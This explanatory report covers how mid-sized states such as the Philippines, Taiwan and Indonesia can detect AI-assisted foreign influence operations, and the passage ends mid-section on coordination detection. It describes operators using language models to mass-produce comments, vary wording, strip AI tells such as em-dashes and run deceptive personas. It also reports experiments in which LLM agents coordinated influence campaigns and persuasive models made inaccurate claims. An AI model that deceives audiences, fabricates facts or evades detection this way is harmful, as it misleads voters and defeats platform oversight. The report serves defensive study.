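# How middle powers without frontier AI labs defend against AI-scaled foreign influence

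## What is a foreign influence operation, and who can see one?

An influence operation is a coordinated effort to shape opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. It is foreign when people in one country aim it at another country's public, or when local people do the work for a foreign state. Governments ran such operations with forged letters and planted newspaper stories long before the internet. Social media gave them direct access to foreign audiences, and AI tools have since made the material cheaper to write, translate and tailor. Networks with links to China and Russia have used such tools since at least 2022, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (Hanhijärvi, 2026), a paper for a Helsinki centre that advises European Union and NATO states.

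In mid-sized countries such as the Philippines, Taiwan and Indonesia, people argue about politics on foreign-owned platforms, and the AI models that help influence operators write to them are mostly foreign too. How well their governments can defend them depends first on what counts as an influence operation, and then on who holds the evidence of one.

### The basic terms

In the last quarter of 2025, Meta removed a network of 154 Facebook accounts, 23 Pages and one Instagram account that posed as Taiwanese. The operators presented Pages such as Taiwan Gossip Net and New Generation Rebellion as the work of Taiwanese volunteers and invited readers to send in anonymous complaints about public affairs. They also used the Pages to promote pro-Beijing views and criticise Taiwan's ruling party. About 93,000 accounts followed at least one of the Pages. The operators wrote in traditional Chinese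 script, as people in Taiwan do, and connected through Taiwanese proxy servers, which made their computers appear to be in Taiwan. But Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) gives China as the network's origin.

Meta removed it for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, meaning accounts that act together while misleading others about who they are. The rule applies whatever the accounts post. A Russian network that Meta removed in the same months mainly shared genuine news articles with readers in Angola, Ghana, Kenya and South Africa. Some researchers define the field more narrowly. Hanhijärvi uses a French definition of "information manipulation" that requires false or consciously distorted information, which would exclude much of what the Russian network shared.

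Foreign interference is covert, deceptive or coercive action by or for a foreign state in another country's affairs. Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy instead defines it as coordinated inauthentic behaviour whose operators are not in the same country as their audience. An earlier version defined it by whom the operators worked for. Reuters' *How China waged an infowar against U.S. interests in the Philippines* (2025) reports that a Manila marketing firm ran fake Filipino personas for the Chinese embassy. Under Meta's current wording, that operation would not count as foreign, so a government that takes its figures from platform labels could miss such cases.

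Attribution means establishing who is behind an operation, with a stated degree of confidence. Some attributions are much more specific than others. For the Taiwan Pages, Meta named a country but no agency. It tied another network "with high confidence" to Ruposters, a Moscow news aggregator, and a third to the public relations wing of Pakistan's military. A foreign ministry deciding whether to summon an ambassador needs to know whether a network "from China" worked for the Chinese government, which is often the hardest thing to prove. Hanhijärvi describes Chinese campaigns that involve Party departments, ministries, the army, private companies and individual influencers, and outsiders struggle to work out their exact roles. Philstar, the Philippine news site behind the *Information Disorder* project, sensibly tells its reporters that similar wording and suspicious timing are leads and that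 content alone does not prove motive.

### Open persuasion and home-grown trolling

States also try to persuade foreigners openly, through embassies, broadcasters and press conferences. This is not interference, even when the message is false. Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024) describes both open persuasion and influence operations. In March 2020 Chinese officials suggested, without evidence, that an American service member had brought the virus to Wuhan, and President Trump responded by calling it the "China virus". These were not influence operations, because both sides spoke under their own names. The influence operations used fake accounts. Chinese intelligence operatives built networks of them to push a similar story about an American army laboratory, according to a US Justice Department complaint, and the US military built fake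 accounts of its own.

Domestic trolling is harder to separate from foreign influence because the methods are the same. Sombatpoonsiri's *Tackling the Disinformation Ecosystem* describes a study by researchers from Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and the Philippines. Before Indonesia's 2024 election, "buzzers", the local name for influence workers, spread rumours that Rohingya refugees in Aceh were stealing from villagers. In December 2023 a mob attacked a refugee shelter. The posts had synchronised timing and similar wording, as in a typical coordinated campaign, but the buzzers the researchers interviewed were homemakers, single mothers and party volunteers. Some worked for pay or hoped to rise in the party, but they also believed they were defending the country. Rules against fake identities are poorly suited to such people, and their campaigns need not involve a foreign state.

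Commercial suppliers make it even harder to tell foreign operations from domestic ones. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) reports that an Israeli company briefly used ChatGPT that year to generate comments about India's elections. A marketing agency that runs fake supporters for a candidate can later run them for an embassy with the same staff and phones. The second job is foreign because of its client, and the proof of that is a contract or bank transfer, which nobody will find by reading the posts.

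### Middle powers and frontier labs

A middle power is a state that has significant regional influence but cannot set global rules alone. Indonesia and Australia clearly fit this definition. Singapore, which is small but rich and diplomatically active, and Taiwan, which most governments do not recognise as a state, fit it only loosely. A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable AI models. The leading labs are American, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Chinese developers are some months behind.

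France, Canada, Japan and South Korea are borderline cases. They are middle powers by the usual measures, and they have companies that train their own language models: Mistral AI in Paris, Cohere in Toronto, Sakana AI in Tokyo and Naver near Seoul. None of these companies leads the field. Still, French or Korean investigators can question a domestic developer under domestic law, while investigators in Manila have no such developer to question. This advantage is probably modest, since an operator who wants to avoid those questions can use a model developed elsewhere.

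### One operation, stage by stage

*Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023) divides an online operation into ten phases. Operators acquire assets, disguise them, gather information, plan, test a platform's defences and evade detection. They post indiscriminately or to a chosen audience, sometimes take over other people's accounts, and try to keep operating after removal. Few operations go through every phase. Stopping any one phase disrupts at least part of the operation, so investigators look for the earliest phase they can see. Which phases they can see depends on who they are.

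OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a cluster of ChatGPT accounts, very likely Russian, that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts with a street address in Israel. The institute published an index of national "sovereignty" that favored Russia and disparaged Western countries.

Its planning is the least visible part. OpenAI names no sponsor and could not determine how the operators were connected to a handful of real people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences. Orders and budgets travel through private channels, though an intelligence service may intercept them or an insider may tell a journalist about them. Operators occasionally reveal their plans to an AI company by using its tools. In a separate operation in Latin America, which OpenAI called "Dark Clark", Russian operators used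 ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

In the next stage, operators acquire assets. Someone registered the Burke Institute's web address in February 2025, which left a record with a domain registrar. The operators also needed accounts on several platforms, and VPN services to hide their location, because OpenAI does not allow access from Russia. Nimmo and Hutchins count SIM cards and bank accounts as assets too, so telecom and payment firms also hold evidence at this stage. Some of those firms may be local. The operators of the fake Taiwanese Pages spent about $15,000 on advertisements, partly in Taiwan dollars. Traces can also turn up in a country the operation does not target. When Russian military intelligence hacked and leaked Clinton campaign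 emails in 2016, it leased one of its servers in Malaysia. Such details rarely become public, but American prosecutors published this one.

An AI company sees the most of an influence operation when its content is being made. OpenAI could read the operators' Russian prompts, including instructions to hide any linguistic sign that the authors were Russian. One operator ordered logos for a dozen Telegram channels about Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Türkiye, and repeatedly asked for summaries of those channels in Russian. The institute's own articles came from elsewhere, and anyone could examine the evidence about them. OpenAI's investigators checked 36 and found that 34 were copies of existing work. Another article called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for traffic light, which suggests machine translation from a Slavic language.

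OpenAI has described AI companies as being between the "upstream" email and internet providers and the "downstream" platforms that carry the finished posts. The companies can't see what operators do with a model run on the operators' own machines. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* reports that one ChatGPT user described a Chinese effort with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts that relied on locally deployed models. OpenAI learned of it only because the user also went to ChatGPT.

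The Burke Institute posts then went out on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. Each platform could see sign-in records only for its own accounts. Outside researchers could follow public posts on all five platforms but had no access to sign-in records. Accounts that looked like ordinary users amplified the institute's articles and did little else. Researchers can spot that pattern, but showing that one team controls the accounts usually requires the platform's data.

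Pick-up by real people is the only stage of an influence operation that leaves most of its evidence inside the target country. The Burke Institute got little pick-up: typical posts drew few views, although the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. Dark Clark got much further. Its front organisation, the Social Research Center, recruited people in Latin America who did honest research without knowing that they worked for Russians, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. A national newsroom or police force can interview the editors, local staff and politicians who dealt with such an operation, but by then it has reached its audience.

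A government without large technology companies tends to see an operation's public output, while foreign firms, many of them American, hold most of the evidence from its earlier stages. These firms often piece that evidence together among themselves. In August 2024 Microsoft exposed a set of Iranian websites. OpenAI used that report to find linked ChatGPT accounts, whose output led to an Instagram account, and Meta then tied that account to a 2021 campaign aimed at Scotland. Together, the three American companies connected two Iranian operations that nobody had publicly linked before. A target state can supply some evidence itself, from local SIM sales, bank records or a hired agency's financial records, if it knows what to look for.

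### Measuring how far an operation has spread

Investigators often describe an operation's reach with the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published through the Brookings Institution in 2020. Its six categories are based on what outsiders can observe, because outsiders rarely know what the operators hoped to achieve.

| Category | How far the operation has spread |
|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform |
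| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Beyond social media: mainstream media amplify it |
| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other high-profile people amplify it |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence |

In roughly the first nine months of 2024, OpenAI disrupted four networks with election content, and it put all four in Category Two. It placed the Burke Institute at the lower end of Category Three. Dark Clark reached Category Five, and Bot Mutiny notes that it is the first operation at that level that OpenAI has disrupted.

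The scale measures how far a campaign spreads but not whether it persuades anyone. That is a fair compromise for campaigns that seek a mass audience, but *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* describes operations that do not need one. Its example is a commercial service that Anthropic shut down in 2025. The service promoted political narratives for paying clients by building relationships through fake personas. An invented policy analyst who wins the trust of three legislative aides might never leave Category One, but in a capital with a small policy elite, that could be more serious than a mass campaign.

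### The American campaign in the Philippines

China, Russia and Iran dominate the public record of influence operations, partly because American companies and officials wrote much of it, but the United States has run them too. In spring 2020 the US military began a covert campaign to discredit Chinese pandemic aid in the Philippines, and Reuters exposed it in June 2024. Military personnel and contractors worked from a psychological operations centre in Tampa, Florida. Reuters found at least 300 accounts on X, then Twitter, that matched former officials' descriptions of the operation. Almost all were created in summer 2020, and they posed as Filipinos under the slogan #Chinaangvirus, Tagalog for "China is the virus". They attacked Chinese masks, test kits and the Sinovac vaccine, which in March 2021 became the first Covid-19 vaccine available in the country. A senior officer told Reuters,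 "We were looking at how we could drag China through the mud." At least six senior State Department officials had objected to the campaign.

The campaign is hard to place on the Breakout Scale. The accounts together had tens of thousands of followers, but Reuters could not determine how widely the posts spread or whether they caused deaths. By June 2021 only 2.1 million of 114 million Filipinos were fully vaccinated, but an earlier scare over a dengue vaccine had already damaged public trust, so the low vaccination rate is weak evidence of the posts' effect.

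The record is clearer on who knew about the campaign. Facebook staff easily identified the military's fake accounts, and the company's executives complained to the Pentagon in summer 2020. In early 2021 they complained to the new administration's National Security Council, which ordered an end to the anti-vaccine messaging that spring. Some deceptive posts continued into the summer. X's investigators used IP addresses and browser data to trace more than 150 accounts to US Central Command and its contractors in Tampa. Those accounts were part of a related campaign that told Muslims in Central Asia and the Middle East that the vaccine contained pork. Reuters does not mention either company warning the Philippine government. The Philippine embassy in Washington did not answer when Reuters asked whether it had known, and X removed the Philippine accounts only after the reporters asked about them.

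The Pentagon's admission was partial. In a document dated 25 June 2024, it told Manila that it "did message Philippines audiences questioning the safety and efficacy of Sinovac". A former presidential spokesman disclosed the document, and Reuters' *U.S. told Philippines it made ‘missteps’ in secret anti-vax propaganda effort* (2024) verified it. A Pentagon spokesman then said an initial review had found that the military was not responsible for the "troubling" posts Reuters had cited. He declined to say whether contractors had run the accounts behind them.

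## What has AI changed in operations aimed at these countries?

AI has greatly reduced the labour that influence operations need, but it has improved their results much less. The American campaign of 2020 needed soldiers, contractors and a psychological operations centre to run a few hundred accounts posing as Filipinos. In early 2025 a Philippine marketing company used ChatGPT to fill comment sections with posts in Taglish, the everyday mix of Tagalog and English. Most publicly documented AI-assisted operations reached almost nobody. The few that did better either already had a large following or had built a front that editors and researchers believed was genuine.

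The record of how AI has changed these operations is lopsided. Much of it comes from OpenAI, which by October 2025 had reported on more than 40 networks that broke its rules, including hackers and scammers. The record leaves out operators who run a model on their own computers, and their work may be better than the work that has been reported.

### Volume

The Philippine company was Comm&Sense Inc, and OpenAI named its campaign "High Five". The comments praised President Ferdinand Marcos and mocked Vice-President Sara Duterte as "Princess Fiona", possibly after the Shrek films. OpenAI mentions no foreign client, so the campaign looks domestic, but the same method would work for any client.

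The company first gave ChatGPT social media posts about political events and asked it to suggest themes for replies. It then had ChatGPT write comments in bulk on each theme, typically up to ten words long. Finally, it had ChatGPT write sales pitches and statistics about the campaign, probably for its current client and for future ones. Dozens of TikTok accounts posted the comments under videos on five channels that the campaign ran. On Facebook, accounts with no friends posted them under news reports.

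The operation posted at least thousands of comments. None that OpenAI found drew more than single-digit likes, replies or shares, and most drew none. The company behind the comments said it aimed to inundate Facebook comment sections, but it posted too few to do so. It generated several hundred comments under one report by the broadcaster ABS-CBN, while the post received about 23,000.

Large numbers of fake comments have more effect where few real people are commenting. "Sneer Review", a network that probably ran from China, posted a TikTok video falsely accusing Mahrang Baloch, a Pakistani activist who has criticised Chinese investment in Balochistan, of appearing in a pornographic film. The operators generated 220 comments in English and Urdu, and the video displayed 199, so most of the shocked comments were probably fake. The same network wrote dozens of Chinese-language comments attacking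 Reversed Front, a Taiwanese game about resisting the Chinese Communist Party, then posted an article claiming that the game faced a widespread backlash.

Large operations still employ a lot of people. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user with links to law enforcement who told ChatGPT about a Chinese effort with hundreds of staff and had the model polish status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". One report listed 300 operators in the user's province alone. Another, written to impress a superior, listed more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, of which fewer than 150, or under 0.3 per cent, drew more than 300 shares or comments.

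### Translation and local idiom

China has a large industry of firms that monitor and steer online opinion for government clients, and most of their business is domestic. Staff who write well in foreign languages are scarce. In *Outsourcing Influence*, a German Marshall Fund study, Ohlberg (2026) expects generative AI to ease the shortage.

The people behind "Stop News", a Russian operation that appears to be run by a marketing company, pasted long Russian texts into ChatGPT and asked it to write short news scripts, then translate them into French for viewers in Africa. An AI-generated newsreader, apparently made with another company's tool, read such scripts on YouTube and TikTok. One caption used the French "ces" where it needed "ses", an error that was not in ChatGPT's translation. OpenAI infers that someone transcribed the audio and that nobody with good French checked the result.

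In late 2025 another operation defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Its operators very likely included people in Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay. They prompted an AI model in English or Russian to write articles and comments in Argentinian Spanish. The user in Pakistan belonged to a for-hire outfit, which would once have needed Spanish speakers for such a job.

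Foreign operators find it harder to get idiom right than grammar. In October 2025, a Chinese campaign against a Japanese politician launched a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont". In November, accounts spreading the same memes switched to more natural Japanese wording with the same meaning. Operation "Nine-emdash Line", which OpenAI traced to China in October 2025, wrote its attacks on President Marcos in English, which many Filipinos understand but most don't use to argue about politics. The only convincing Taglish in these cases came from High Five, whose operators could judge it for themselves. Models also do worse in smaller languages, which may protect speakers of Cebuano or Ilocano for a while.

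The case for worry in Indonesia comes from a scam centre, very likely in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT and an automated chatbot to run a fake dating service for Indonesian men. Its staff also used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers. Their messages suggest that they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and took thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify these figures. An influence operator could also use AI translation to run a bilingual office.

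*Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas, Ness et al., 2025) draws on interviews with fact-checkers, journalists and officials in Taiwan and India, and with influencers, political consultants and advertisers in India who make such material. It found that creators used AI mainly for efficiency, to translate messages, turn text into audio or video, and evade human and automated detection. Deception was a smaller part of AI's use than public alarm over deepfakes suggests. Indian creators often left their use of AI obvious because an evident fake carried less legal and reputational risk.

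### Wording that no longer repeats

Investigators used to find many fake networks by searching for identical posts. A language model can easily phrase one argument in a hundred ways, which makes this method less effective.

In a case from early 2026 that OpenAI calls "Fish Food", ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network with some 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel, generated seven English tweets from a single prompt. Six of them appeared on X under six different accounts, none with a declared tie to Rybar. OpenAI could match the tweets because it held the originals, but to an outside researcher they would have looked like the posts of six people with similar opinions.

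The same accounts supplied Telegram channels with comments on an article accusing Germany of building an influence network in Moldova. The article came from REST Media, an outlet that open-source researchers have linked to Rybar. Three channels each posted a differently worded comment with a link to the article.

Many operators still reuse old material despite having access to AI. The Nine-emdash Line network reused hashtags, images and videos from earlier Chinese operations. Its most damaging item was a video, not made by OpenAI's models, that purported to show Marcos taking drugs. The Philippine government had already denounced it as fake. Philstar's reporters found part of the network on X without OpenAI's help, and those accounts were still posting after OpenAI had banned the operators from ChatGPT. In 2026, an X account from a separate Chinese cluster posted images of Marcos that Nine-emdash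 accounts had shared before.

Some operators try to hide signs that AI wrote their text. OpenAI named one operation Nine-emdash Line partly for the long dashes that ChatGPT tends to use. By early 2026 another operator, probably based in Russia and writing for African news sites, was asking for text without them. A Ghanaian site published one of that operator's articles with the dashes removed, which left a sentence garbled.

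### Invented people

A persona is the invented identity behind a fake account, and AI can supply its name, face, biography and opinions. The Nine-emdash operators built their personas badly. Their accounts kept default names, used stock photographs and often got replies only from each other. The operators once criticized Hong Kong democracy activists from one account and praised the same activists from another.

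OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes more patient work by a cluster whose members probably belonged to a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. A report they uploaded to ChatGPT explained how to run Facebook accounts that last. It advised operators to build a believable daily life first, with posts about lifestyle and current affairs, and then have the accounts interact so that support looked spontaneous. It also recommended keeping backup accounts and separating the accounts' activity so that Facebook would not notice coordination. The cluster also posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers and clerks, who urged a YouTuber to say more about American failings. The campaign mainly targeted Americans and drew almost no engagement.

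A second cluster in the same report, "Tech and Tariffs", also requested posts in Japanese and, for Taiwanese readers, in traditional Chinese script, but did no better than the first.

Articles by fake experts and journalists have spread further than posts by fake neighbours. The African articles from the operator that avoided dashes often carried the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a PhD from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no trace of Godsin in Norwegian research records, and his photograph matched the profile of a law student in St Petersburg. His byline appeared on 53 articles, including one in South Africa's *Sunday Independent*. An Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 used seven invented Western journalists to place nearly 100 articles (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted*, 2026). Editors who accept free commentary give these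 operations an audience and credibility, and small newsrooms with pages to fill are easy targets.

### ChatGPT's refusal to plan a campaign in Japan

In mid-October 2025 the Chinese law-enforcement user asked ChatGPT to help discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month and had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia. The plan was to spread negative comments about her, send Japanese politicians complaints from fake email accounts in the names of foreign residents, stir up anger over the cost of living, accuse her of far-right leanings, turn attention to American tariffs, and praise life in Inner Mongolia.

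ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report, which closely followed the draft plan but no longer mentioned Inner Mongolia. The campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI then searched for the hashtags named in the report and found them on X, Pixiv and Blogspot, attached to memes that its models did not appear to have made.

The refusal mattered little. In the user's other reports, teams in the province said they had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, Chinese open-weight models that anyone can download and run privately.

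The campaign did Takaichi little visible harm. The most-viewed meme that OpenAI found on Pixiv had 108 views, and the YouTube videos each had fewer than 10. The user said platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days, so some of the evidence had probably disappeared before OpenAI looked.

### GoLaxy and the profiling of targets

The boldest claims for AI in influence operations come from the internal documents of GoLaxy, a Beijing firm that grew out of a computing institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In August 2025, two Vanderbilt University professors made 399 pages of these documents public. *The GoLaxy Documents*, by Goldstein and Benson, presents them as evidence of propaganda at scale. The documents centre on a product called the "Smart Propaganda System", or GoPro.

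The firm says the system starts by tracking social media accounts in bulk and sorting them by opinion. The AI Incident Database (2025), a public register of harm involving AI, summarises reports that GoLaxy tracked 180,000 Twitter accounts in Hong Kong in 2020 to counter opposition to the new National Security Law.

It then builds profiles. Doublethink Lab, a Taipei research group, reviewed the Taiwan material and counted detailed files on 170 politicians, data on 75 parties and nearly 24,000 civic associations, and about 23 million household registration records from closed databases (The Online Citizen, *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan*, 2026). The number of household records is close to Taiwan's whole population. The politicians' files, including one on President William Lai, cover party, career, birthplace, residence, education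 and religion, according to the Taipei Times (2026).

The last step is to write and post the messages. GoLaxy claims that GoPro can mine a person's profile and write messages to suit it, using accounts that adapt as the conversation goes on and avoid detection. The documents describe personas made for individual readers. Goldstein told The Record that earlier political targeting used 10 or 20 variables and crude categories such as single mothers in Michigan.

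There is much less evidence of this activity outside the documents. Ohlberg reports that researchers traced fake accounts listed in the files and found them at an early stage, with no sign yet of sophisticated campaigns. The fully autonomous systems seemed to be still largely in testing. Before Taiwan's January 2024 election, GoLaxy reportedly recommended messages to weaken the ruling Democratic Progressive Party. This does not show that the messages were used, and a firm that sells to officials has good reason to exaggerate. Defense One (2025) notes that nobody has publicly confirmed direct government control of GoLaxy, although researchers saw signs of work with senior intelligence, party and military bodies. The company has denied building a bot network.

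Ohlberg points out that GoLaxy is one of many competing vendors, and that even officials in minor Chinese cities now want suppliers who cover Western platforms and control thousands of fake accounts. This is more troubling than GoLaxy's product, because its customers could switch to another vendor if it closed. However, these firms gained their experience in China, where the state can delete the opposing side's posts. They cannot do that on Facebook, so tools designed for a censored internet may work poorly on open platforms.

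The Taiwan database is probably the most dangerous part of the documents, regardless of what GoPro can do. A file on a politician's career, home and religion helps operators choose a rumour or a line of harassment, even if people write every word. The Chinese police user's reports described this kind of work against dissidents abroad. Operators posted a fake obituary and pictures of a gravestone for one living critic, and reported another's replies on X thousands of times to get the platform to restrict the account.

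### Software that runs the accounts

Unlike a text generator, an AI agent can read the replies to its posts, decide what to do next and do it without waiting for instructions. No public case yet shows a foreign state running a whole influence operation this way. Most Chinese commercial systems still manage human commenters. One, called "Army Dog", assigns them tasks, distributes talking points and tracks what they post. The Facebook planners of 2026 took a step towards agents when they asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms. The closest example in practice is the Indonesian dating scam, in which a chatbot posing as a receptionist greeted victims and passed them on to staff.

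In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) gave political personas to small models that run on ordinary computers and used software instead of human judges to score the output. The models stayed in character, and the persona explained more of their behaviour than the choice of model did. When a model had to answer opponents, it kept to its ideology more firmly and produced extreme content more often. If that carries over to real platforms, a client banned by an American AI company could switch to a small model and lose little. The same consistency could help defenders spot these personas, since real people don't stay so strictly in character. Olejnik measured only what the models wrote, not whether it changed readers' opinions.

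Orlando, Ye, La Gatta and colleagues at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute tested whether such agents would coordinate without being told how (*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, 2025). They simulated a social network of ten influence agents and forty ordinary users, all of them language models. In the simplest version, the influence agents shared only a goal. In the second they also knew who their teammates were, and in the third they discussed strategy and voted on it. With more structure, the agents synchronised their reposts more closely, told more similar stories and spread their hashtags faster. Knowing who their teammates were produced almost as much coordination as discussing and voting on strategy.

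One person with a list of accounts could in principle produce the behaviour that once took an office with shift managers. The experiment did not test whether people would listen, because its audience was also made up of language models.

### Can AI change a voter's mind?

Controlled experiments provide good evidence that conversations with AI models can change voters' views of candidates. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek, Lewis and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments during three election campaigns, in which participants were randomly assigned to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. In the United States, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points on a 100-point scale, a larger effect than studies usually find for television advertising. Among 1,530 people in Canada and 2,118 in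 Poland, opposing voters shifted by about ten points. The models persuaded mainly with factual claims and evidence, some of it wrong, and were much less persuasive when the researchers barred them from using facts. In all three countries, the models that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

The reason the effect was so much larger in Canada and Poland is unclear. American voters may already have heard more about their candidates. If so, elections in mid-sized countries, where candidates draw less coverage, could be easier to influence, but three elections are too few to establish this.

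*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), a larger British study, tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 participants. Training a model to persuade raised its persuasive effect by up to 51 per cent, and better instructions raised it by up to 27 per cent. Tailoring messages to individuals added little. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. These results bear directly on GoLaxy's sales pitch, because they suggest that a state gains less from holding 23 million profiles than from using a model trained to persuade.

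These results do not transfer easily to a comment section. The participants had agreed to join a study and stayed for an exchange of several turns, whereas High Five's comments were ten words long and hardly anyone reacted to them. The trials show what a model can do once it has a person's attention, which influence operators mostly fail to get. The results could most obviously apply to private messaging, where a persona can hold a long conversation that no outsider sees. Operators already use private messaging for fraud.

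### What decides how far a post travels

The six Rybar tweets are the best test so far of whether AI makes operations succeed. One, from an account with over 600,000 followers, drew more than 150,000 views, while another, from an account with 827 followers, drew 57. The same model wrote both from the same prompt, so OpenAI concludes that account size probably mattered more than the AI origin of the text.

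The comparison covers only six posts, which were not randomly assigned to accounts. It includes no human-written tweets, so it cannot show whether AI made the text better or worse than what Rybar's staff would have written. It does rule out that AI text attracts an audience on its own.

Follower counts do not fully explain the differences in views either. On the TikTok channel that carried Stop News's newsreader, which had about 1,900 followers, one video had 63,300 views and another had 87. High Five's five channels had between 6,000 and 12,000 followers each, and views on their videos ranged from under 100 to over a million. The presenters, style and following stayed much the same, so something else made the difference. It may have been purchased views or TikTok's recommendation system, which shows videos to people who do not follow the channel. A government cannot tell which without data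 that TikTok holds.

The table shows how far the main operations got, with OpenAI's rating of each on the six-step Breakout Scale. The ratings are from OpenAI's case reports, except Dark Clark's, which is as reported in Bot Mutiny.

| Operation | Apparent origin and main audience | Observed reach | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| High Five | Philippine firm; Philippines | Comments drew single-digit reactions or none | Two |
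| Nine-emdash Line | China; Philippines, Vietnam, Hong Kong, United States | Replies and reposts came mostly from its own accounts | Two |
| Stop News | Russia; Africa, Britain | About 255,000 YouTube views over 50 videos, no sign of resharing | Two |
| Sneer Review | China; Taiwan, Pakistan, United States | About 10,000 views per tweet from its main account, partly suspect | Low Three |
| Campaign against Takaichi | China; Japan | 108 views for the most-seen Pixiv meme | None given |
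| Fish Food | Russia; several languages | 57 to over 150,000 views per tweet | High Three |
| Rudnev campaign | Several countries; Argentina | Articles on regional news sites | Low Four |
| "Manuel Godsin" articles | Russia; sub-Saharan Africa | Articles on mainstream news sites | Low Four |
| Tech and Tariffs | China; United States, Taiwan, Japan, Italy | Little or no engagement | One |
| Dark Clark | Russia; Latin America | Operators reported that news outlets repeated false stories | Five |

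Some ratings are uncertain. OpenAI first put Stop News in Category Three because it seemed to have partnerships with British websites. It lowered the rating by one category after VIGINUM, France's agency for tracking foreign digital interference, and other researchers found that the operators had probably exploited technical flaws to add their articles without the sites' knowledge.

Engagement may also be a poor measure of success. The Taiwanese defenders whom Daepp and colleagues interviewed worried less about any single deception than about operations that distort how common an opinion seems. A reader who scrolls past forty hostile comments without reacting may still conclude that the country is angry, and likes and shares would not capture that effect. People still have to see the posts, which rules out most of the Takaichi material. High Five's comments under the ABS-CBN report could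 have had this effect, since the audience there was real and the fakes were a small minority in it.

The operations that reached mainstream media all did so through people or institutions. Dark Clark got furthest, and OpenAI saw little of its published material being written with ChatGPT. Its front, the Social Research Center, claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Antoniuk reports that local recruits appear to have written much of what the center published. Dark Clark's Russian operators did use ChatGPT to make some fake leaked documents. Their claims of press coverage deserve some doubt because they were reporting to their boss, but OpenAI rated the operation two steps above anything Rybar's content farm achieved.

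The ChatGPT user who wrote Rybar's tweets also drafted proposals for covert work in Africa, which suggest that Rybar knows it has to spend money on local agents, large public events and paid articles in the French-language press. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no sign on the ground that anyone had carried out the plans.

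## How can a state detect an operation from outside the platforms?

An analyst at a Manila newspaper or a Jakarta ministry can't see the prompts used to write a set of posts or the login records of the accounts that published them. Outsiders can still find many operations, because accounts under common control tend to behave alike even when their posts are worded differently. But outsiders need many posts to see the pattern, and their list of suspects includes many real people.

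### Content, behaviour and infrastructure

Content signals are features of the post itself, such as a claim, a slogan, a reused photograph or an odd turn of phrase. Anyone who can read the post can see them, but they are weak evidence of who is behind it. The Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism (PCIJ) publishes five "red flags" for pro-China content, such as repeating Beijing's maritime claims or condemning the United States while never criticising China. A Filipino with sincere anti-American views would raise several of them. Some of the influencers PCIJ describes attended a two-week programme in Beijing in 2023, but PCIJ cautions that attendance doesn't make anyone a foreign asset, and that it is hard to tell whether these influencers act independently, for a political client or for advertising income.

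AI has also weakened some of the clues in the content itself. Investigators in Taiwan long relied on mistakes made in converting mainland China's simplified characters to Taiwan's traditional ones. AI helps operators avoid those mistakes, according to Daepp and colleagues.

Behaviour signals include when accounts post, which links they share, whose posts they boost and which replies they copy. Most of this is public, so outsiders can use it if the platform lets them collect enough of it. Ethan Tu, founder of the research group Taiwan AI Labs, told Daepp and colleagues about accounts that argued on the Taiwanese forum PTT and, at the same time, in English in the United States. Few real users could have switched languages that quickly and well.

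The strongest signals are in an operation's infrastructure, meaning its login addresses, devices, phone numbers and payments. Platforms keep nearly all of this data private, and a state can reach only the parts that pass through its own telecom firms and banks. A few signals are public, including domain registrations and the number X assigns to each account, which encodes when the account was created. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (Ichikawa, Sugano et al., 2026) used those numbers to study a large population of spam accounts and found a median gap of 8.9 seconds between one account's creation and the next. Since late 2025, X has also shown the country where an account appears to be based, although a VPN can make this inaccurate.

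### How to find accounts that act together

Coordination detection uses signals from how accounts behave. It starts with a collection of posts on a topic, such as an election or a disputed reef, that records the time and account name of each post. Investigators need to save the posts early because platforms and operators both delete evidence. Philstar's reporters start by archiving posts, accounts, media and timestamps. Analysts also drop accounts with too little activity to compare. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020), which set out a widely used version of the method, excluded accounts with fewer than ten retweets.

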